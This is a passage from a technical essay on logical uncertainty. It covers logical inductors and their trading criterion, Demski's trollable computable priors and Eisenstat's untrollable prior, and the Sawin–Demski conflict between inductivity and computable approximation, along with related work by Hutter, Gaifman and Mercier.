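Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the sentence is proved on day 10, the trader has put at most $5 at risk. From then on, every share is worth $1 in every world consistent with what has been proved, so the trader gains 50 cents a day. The market fails the criterion because the trader can make unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount.

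A trader can also profit from sentences that PA never settles, because of how step 4 values holdings. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but doesn't prove either φ or ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once "φ or ψ" has been proved, at least one of the two is true in every open world, so the shares are together worth at least $10. If the prices don't change, the trader can keep repeating this.

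Traders' orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Without this restriction, the reasoner would have no good price to post for a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, because a trader could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price. A continuous trader who buys at some prices and sells at others must do neither at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues use this to build a logical inductor. They combine the possible traders into one "supertrader", taking more of them into account each day, and find prices at which the supertrader has no trade worth making.

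Coherence in the limit now follows, because a trader could make unlimited profit without risk if the limiting prices were incoherent. First, the price of each sentence must converge. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. Next, suppose that PA proves that φ and ψ exclude each other, but that their prices settle at $0.50 and $0.40 while the price of "φ or ψ" settles at $0.80. A trader waits until the prices have nearly stopped moving and the proof of exclusion has been found. Each day after that, it sells one share of φ and one of ψ for a total of about $0.90 and buys one share of "φ or ψ" for about $0.80. If φ or ψ is true, the trader owes $1 on one of the shares it sold and collects $1 on the share it bought. If neither is true, none of the shares pays out. Either way the trader makes about ten cents a day, which the criterion forbids,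 so the three prices must add up in the limit. No trader could know in advance when the prices will have settled, but the criterion also rules out profits by a trader that simply has the right starting day written into its strategy.

Approximate coherence at finite times comes from traders who bet on patterns. For any efficiently computable sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, and so on, the price of φₙ on day n must approach $1, even if the proof will not arrive for a very long time. If that price kept dropping below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share on one of those days, wait for the proof, collect $1, and only then buy again, making at least five cents each time with never more than $1 at risk. The same argument applies to mutually exclusive claims. If exactly one of three sentences is provably true for each n, but their day-n prices keep summing to 90 cents, a trader can buy one share of each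 and wait for the proof that one of them pays.

*Logical Induction* gives the example of a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2. PA can prove this for each single output, by tracing the program's run, but not in general. For large enough n, a logical inductor is nearly certain by day n that the nth output is 0, 1 or 2, even if the run hasn't finished. How confident it becomes in the general claim is a question about inductivity. Logical inductors also fill the gap left by inductive coherence. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

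These are strong results, but like every requirement on limits, they do not guarantee good behavior on any particular day. A logical inductor may still be certain of both "f(7) = 0" and "f(7) = 1". Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the bounds on how quickly the good behavior begins are poor.

### Conditioning on what someone proves

A more traditional reasoner would have a single computable prior and condition on each theorem as it arrives. Demski liked this approach because an agent that updates on new proofs by Bayes' rule responds to them as its earlier self would have wanted. The prior could not be coherent over PA, but it could obey some weaker logic that an algorithm can check. Demski (2016), in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, then found a serious problem. Someone who chooses which theorems to prove to such a reasoner can push its beliefs up or down at will without telling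 it anything false.

The simplest version of the argument is due mainly to Garrabrant. Suppose P is computable, respects "and", "or" and "not", and never assigns probability 0 to a theorem of PA. Take any sentence x whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

- Some theorem t has P(t | x) of at most 1/2. Otherwise every theorem would score above 1/2 given x, and every refutable sentence would score below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. An algorithm could then separate theorems from refutable sentences, which the program g shows to be impossible.
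- Since t is a theorem, so is "x implies t". Prove this to the reasoner. It rules out the cases where x is true and t is false, which made up at least half of the probability of x. It rules out nothing where x is false. The odds of x therefore fall by at least half.
- The updated probabilities meet the same conditions, so the trick works again with another theorem.

If x starts at 50%, ten such theorems bring it below 0.1%. Doing the same to its negation pushes x up. Demski compares this to learning that the axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the same size. Someone who finds that conclusion absurd may reasonably doubt the axiom. But a computable prior leaves an unlimited supply of such surprises for every sentence and for its negation.

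Conditioning on "PA proves t" instead of t does not remove the problem. Demski proved a similar result for priors of that kind, which respect a logic in which everything provable is true. The result covers a narrower class of sentences, but the probabilities of some of those sentences can still swing back and forth forever.

The trick also works on sentences that PA settles, until the proof arrives, so it matters even if beliefs about sentences that nobody will ever settle do not. The reasoner may be badly wrong about something it could later check. Demski worried less about a malicious teacher than about reasoners who mislead themselves by the order in which they happen to look for proofs. Someone at MIRI suggested that the real mistake was to ignore where the information came from. If a person hands you only the blue balls from a pit, you should not conclude that most of the balls are blue.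 Demski agreed that a reasoner ought to model the person who selects the proofs, but had not found a good way to do it.

Sam Eisenstat found a simple one, which *An Untrollable Mathematician* (Demski, 2018) describes. It starts from the same kind of random sequence of sentences as Demski's prior. Each draw comes from a fixed distribution μ that gives every sentence positive probability, but it only has to be consistent with earlier draws under the rules for "and", "or" and "not", which an algorithm can check. Eisenstat then treats the sequence as the order in which facts are announced. When the reasoner sees a proof of t at step n, it conditions on "the nth announcement was t".

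Eisenstat thus drops the assumption that learning a theorem means conditioning on the theorem itself or on its provability. In the earlier argument, "x implies t" counted against x because it was less likely to be true if x was true. Here the reasoner treats the announcement as a random draw, and the next draw could still be x. So while x remains open, its probability stays between μ(x) and 1 − μ(¬x), whatever anyone has proved so far. The probabilities also converge, and the limit depends only on which sentences are eventually announced, not on their order. If these include all the theorems of PA, the limit is coherent over PA. Unlike Demski's original prior, this one can be computed to any chosen accuracy in a known time, because x or its negation will almost certainly have been drawn by then.

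The protection is weak for most sentences. A reader of Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018) pointed out that the values of μ sum to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a μ above, say, one in a million. For all the others, the guaranteed range is nearly the whole interval from 0 to 1. Another commenter called the method "a bit cheaty" because the reasoner never learns that somebody is selecting what it sees. Even after a long run of hand-picked theorems, it expects the next one to be drawn from μ. Demski still regarded logical induction as the "gold standard". Its prices converge regardless of the order in which the theorems arrive, but they are not exactly a Bayesian probability distribution.

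Appel tried to make Eisenstat's prior learn constraints that past theorems have obeyed and predict that future ones will obey them. This left problems open, including how to combine predictions about what is true with predictions about which sentences will be announced and when. Appel also noticed that Eisenstat's prior retains some logical omniscience. Its probabilities must be consistent with every consequence of "and", "or" and "not", so they leave no uncertainty about whether a huge formula built from these words is contradictory, even when checking would take far longer than anyone has.

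## Inductivity: why it clashes with computability, and what to give up

A logical inductor becomes nearly certain, input by input, that the slow program from the previous section outputs 0, 1 or 2. Inductivity also requires the probability of the general claim "for every x, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on x" to approach 1, because the claim is a true Π1 sentence. MIRI kept coherence by requiring it only in the limit and requiring something weaker before then. Inductivity is already a condition on the limit, so it can't be kept in the same way.

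### What certainty about Π1 sentences costs

Will Sawin and Abram Demski found the conflict at a MIRI workshop in July 2013, and MIRI released their report in December 2014. They proved that, under some plausible coherence requirements, an algorithm whose estimates converge and give every true Π1 sentence a limit of 1 must give arbitrarily low limits to some short true Π2 sentences.

A single weak requirement forces the estimates for a false Π2 sentence to have a limit of exactly 0. The requirement is that if two sentences provably exclude each other, the limits of their estimates sum to at most 1. Suppose the Π2 sentence "for every x there is a y such that ψ(x, y)" is false. Then for some number k, the sentence "no y satisfies ψ(k, y)" is true. This is a Π1 sentence, so its estimates have limit 1. It provably excludes the Π2 sentence, whose estimates must therefore have limit 0.

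So every false Π2 sentence ends at 0. Suppose every true one ended above 0. Then a Π2 sentence would be true exactly when there is a stage after which all its estimates stay above some fixed positive number. This is a Σ2 test, meaning it has the form "there is … such that for every …", and no Σ2 test can pick out the true Π2 sentences. To see why this one fails, let h be a program that refers to its own code, and let θ be the Π2 sentence "h halts on every input". On input k, h searches for a stage n ≥ k at which Mₙ(θ) is below 1/(k + 1), and halts if it finds one.

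- If P(θ) were positive, the estimates for θ would eventually stay above some positive number. On a large enough k, h would search forever, so θ would be false. But false Π2 sentences have limit 0.
- So P(θ) = 0. The estimates then fall below 1/(k + 1) at some stage after k, whatever k is. Therefore h halts on every input, and θ is true.

The reasoner ends up certain that h runs forever on some input, although h always halts.

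Asking for slightly less than certainty doesn't help. Suppose every true Π1 sentence gets a limit of at least 0.99, so that false Π2 sentences get at most 0.01. Now let h, on input k, search for an estimate of θ below 0.02 at stage k or later. If θ were false, its estimates would eventually stay below 0.02, so h would halt on every input and θ would be true. Therefore θ is true and h halts on every input. This means that θ's estimates fall below 0.02 infinitely often, so their limit is at most 0.02.

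The case-checking algorithm from the first section gives the right limit to every Π1 sentence. If we extend it to return 0 for every other sentence, it still meets the weak coherence requirement, but it rejects every true Π2 sentence. This is a problem because conditioning can never raise a probability of 0. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore present the theorem as a conflict between computable approximability, inductivity, non-dogmatism and a very weak form of coherence.

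### Gödel's argument with a halting oracle

No algorithm can approximate in the limit an assignment that is both fully coherent and inductive, even if non-dogmatism is not required. One can show this by repeating the argument that no algorithm computes a coherent P, this time for a more powerful kind of machine.

A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program ever halts. Suppose an algorithm approximates a coherent, inductive P by producing estimates that converge to P(φ) for each sentence φ. A machine with a halting oracle could then find P(φ) to within 0.1. For each stage N in turn, the machine uses the oracle to check whether any two estimates from stage N onward differ by more than 0.1. The oracle can do this because a program can search for such a pair and halt only if it finds one. Since the estimates converge, there is no such pair for some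 N, and the estimate at that stage is within 0.1 of P(φ).

Let T be PA plus all true Π1 sentences. Inductivity gives every added axiom probability 1. A proof in T uses only finitely many axioms, so by coherence every theorem of T also has probability 1, and every sentence T refutes has probability 0. The machine can therefore separate T's theorems from the sentences T refutes, which is enough to extend T to a complete theory.

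Gödel's argument rules this out. A machine with a halting oracle can apply the test "is P(φ) above 1/2?" to the sentence "this machine outputs 0", then output 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. T can prove what this machine outputs. If the oracle answers that a program halts, PA can prove it by tracing the run. If the oracle answers that a program never halts, that answer is a true Π1 sentence and so an axiom of T. T therefore proves or refutes the sentence about the machine's output, and the test gives the wrong answer for it, as it did for the program g in the previous section.

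No ordinary algorithm can approximate a coherent assignment that meets MIRI's version of inductivity, but an algorithm with a halting oracle could, by running Demski's random process from the axioms of T. Even with the oracle, no algorithm can approximate an assignment P that meets Gaifman's full condition and is coherent over PA. Mercier and colleagues proved that such a P gives every arithmetical sentence its truth value in the standard model. Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If some formula defined P, then "P(φ) = 1" would do just that, so no formula defines P. But arithmetic can define anything that an algorithm approximates, with or without a halting oracle, since it can express "for every margin there is a stage after which the estimates stay within it".

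Mercier and colleagues show that if P violates Gaifman's condition, it must give some probability to nonstandard numbers. Suppose instead that P gives weight only to models in which every element has a name, as every standard number does. In such a model, a general claim can fail only if one of its named cases fails. The claim therefore holds in exactly those models where case 0, case 1, case 2 and so on all hold. Its probability is then the limit, as n grows, of the probability that cases 0 through n all hold, which is Gaifman's condition.

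### Keeping the condition without an algorithm

Hutter and colleagues keep Gaifman's condition because they want a prior that can learn general laws. Suppose a prior treats the color of each raven as an independent toss of a fair coin. After a million black ravens, it still gives probability 1/2 to the next one being black, and it remains certain that a non-black raven exists. This happens because it gives "all ravens are black" probability 0 from the start. A starting probability above 0 is not enough to fix this. In the coin example from the first section, confidence in the law can get stuck at 0.2 without Gaifman's condition.

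Hutter and colleagues prove that these are the only two obstacles. A model is "separating" if, roughly, the language can name everything in it that makes a difference. A prior can learn every universal claim that has a separating model exactly when it meets Gaifman's condition and gives positive probability to every sentence that has a separating model. Learning all of these claims therefore requires Gaifman's condition.

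They also construct a prior of this kind:

1. List all the sentences that have a separating model.
2. Choose one such model for each sentence.
3. Give the ith model weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they sum to 1.
4. Let the probability of a sentence be the total weight of the chosen models in which it is true.

If "all ravens are black" is third on the list, its probability starts at 1/12 or more and approaches 1 as we observe more black ravens.

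Nobody can carry out step 1, because no algorithm decides which sentences have a separating model. Hutter and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the reasoning agent in their worked example "fictitious" and leaving the search for good approximations to future work. An uncomputable ideal can still be useful, and they argue that it is usually easier to obtain asymptotic results first and improve them afterwards.

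The prior of Hutter and colleagues has no computable approximation, a result that Garrabrant and colleagues credit to Sawin and Demski. Solomonoff's universal predictor is also uncomputable, but an algorithm can approximate it from below. Conditioning also preserves Gaifman's condition, so a reasoner who conditions this prior on PA immediately becomes certain of every truth of arithmetic and can learn only about other things, such as ravens.

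Gaifman and Snir accept that consequence. Their framework holds arithmetic fixed, so by Tarski's theorem no formula can define the whole probability assignment. They require definability only for what they call elementary empirical sentences, such as "toss 3 landed heads and toss 5 did not". These contain no quantifiers, and their probabilities determine those of all other sentences. This is reasonable for scientists, because someone estimating a coin's bias uses arithmetic to state hypotheses and has no interest in assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements.

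Mercier and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of a rich language. The only arithmetic in an elementary empirical sentence is the numerals, so the definable part of the prior covers none of the more complex hypotheses for which one wanted arithmetic. One could extend the definable part to arithmetical sentences up to some fixed number of quantifiers. But a computable prior would then cover only sentences whose quantifiers all have explicit bounds ("for every x below 1,000"), and Mercier and colleagues consider this restriction too severe to be worth pursuing.

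### Keeping the algorithm without the condition

Mercier and colleagues drop Gaifman's condition and require only coherence over PA. An old construction then gives a probability assignment that an algorithm can approximate. It goes through all sentences in a fixed order and adds each one to PA unless the theory built so far refutes it, in which case it adds the negation. Every sentence in the resulting complete theory gets probability 1, and every other sentence gets 0. Conditioning doesn't change such an assignment, but a weighted mixture of several, built from different starting facts about the empirical predicates, does respond to evidence.

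Even so, they conclude that such priors are not accessible enough to use, writing that "a miss here is as good as a mile", because nobody knows how fast the estimates converge. Statisticians also rely on results about infinite samples, but they usually know how quickly the error shrinks as the sample grows. Mercier and colleagues also prove that the estimates cannot be known to approach every probability from below. If a coherent P had such estimates, those for ¬φ would give an upper bound on P(φ), and the two bounds would make P computable.

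They suggest requiring only that a reasoner who has learned A and "A implies B" be certain of B. Eisenstat's prior, described in the previous section, has this property and is computable.

Their criticism also applies to the limit of a logical inductor, which an algorithm can approximate only in the same sense. But Garrabrant and colleagues see the main appeal of logical inductors in prices that become reasonable long before the proofs arrive, rather than in the limit. This answers the criticism only in part, because their bounds on when prices become reasonable are poor.

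Garrabrant and colleagues gave up inductivity, but a logical inductor still does much of what someone might want inductivity for. One example is the sequence of sentences "PA has no proof of a contradiction with fewer than f(n) symbols", where f can be any computable function, such as 10 to the power 10ⁿ. If PA is consistent, it proves each of these sentences, because each needs only a finite check. The sentences are also quick to write down, so the price of the nth one on day n approaches $1, even though the check would take vastly longer. Garrabrant and colleagues describe this as learning to trust the theory. Similarly, if a program never deletes a certain file, then for large enough n, a logical inductor is nearly certain by day n that the program won't delete the file in its first f(n) steps. For most practical purposes, this is as useful as near certainty that the program will never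 delete it.

### A limit below 1 for a true sentence

The price of Con(PA) itself does not approach $1. If it did, the price of its negation would approach 0. A trader could then buy one share of the negation when the price drops below 50 cents, another when it drops below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, spending less than $1 in total for as many shares as it liked. PA never proves Con(PA), so on every day there is an open world where the negation is true and each share is worth $1. The trader's possible winnings therefore grow without limit while it risks at most $1, which violates the criterion. By the same argument with the roles reversed, the price of Con(PA) does not approach 0 either. More generally, the limiting price of any sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes lies strictly between 0 and 1, by a margin that depends on the sentence's complexity.

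Con(PA) is true, so every share this trader buys is worthless in the ordinary numbers. The trader counts as exploiting the market only because the criterion also includes the shares' value in worlds where a nonstandard number codes a contradiction. Someone who uses "number" in the ordinary sense could fairly object that such winnings shouldn't count. The result can also be worse than slight underconfidence, because the theorem puts the limit somewhere between 0 and 1 but doesn't guarantee that it is high.

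This is arguably proper caution, since a reasoner who has only checked cases can never rule out a later counterexample. And no change to the criterion could completely remove the unwanted worlds while keeping the method computable and coherent in the limit, because the result would be an inductive method of the kind Gödel's argument rules out.

People can also correct this error. If they accept Con(PA), they can condition on it, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the resulting prices form a logical inductor over PA plus Con(PA). They could also start from set theory. Either way, somebody has to keep choosing axioms, since each stronger theory has its own consistency sentence. But a reasoner whose probability for a true Π2 sentence has gone to 0 cannot condition on that sentence. This seems a strong reason to give up inductivity before non-dogmatism, at least for a reasoner that people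 want to be able to correct.

Part of the conflict has nothing to do with algorithms. Garrabrant describes it as a very basic desirable property that P(s) = 1 only when s is provable. Taken literally, this property conflicts with inductivity in the case of Con(PA), even without Sawin and Demski's theorem.

Hutter and colleagues distinguish two versions of non-dogmatism. The strong version gives positive probability to every sentence that has a model, and they show that it can conflict with Gaifman's condition. One example in arithmetic is the negation of Con(PA), which is true in some models of PA but only in nonstandard ones. The weaker version gives positive probability only to sentences with a separating model, and it is compatible with the condition. For a reasoner that already accepts PA, the weaker version keeps the probability of true sentences from going to 0 but lets that of the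 negation of Con(PA) do so. An ideal reasoner could satisfy both this version and inductivity by giving every truth probability 1 and every falsehood probability 0. Sawin and Demski's theorem shows that no algorithm can approximate any assignment that satisfies both and is at least weakly coherent.
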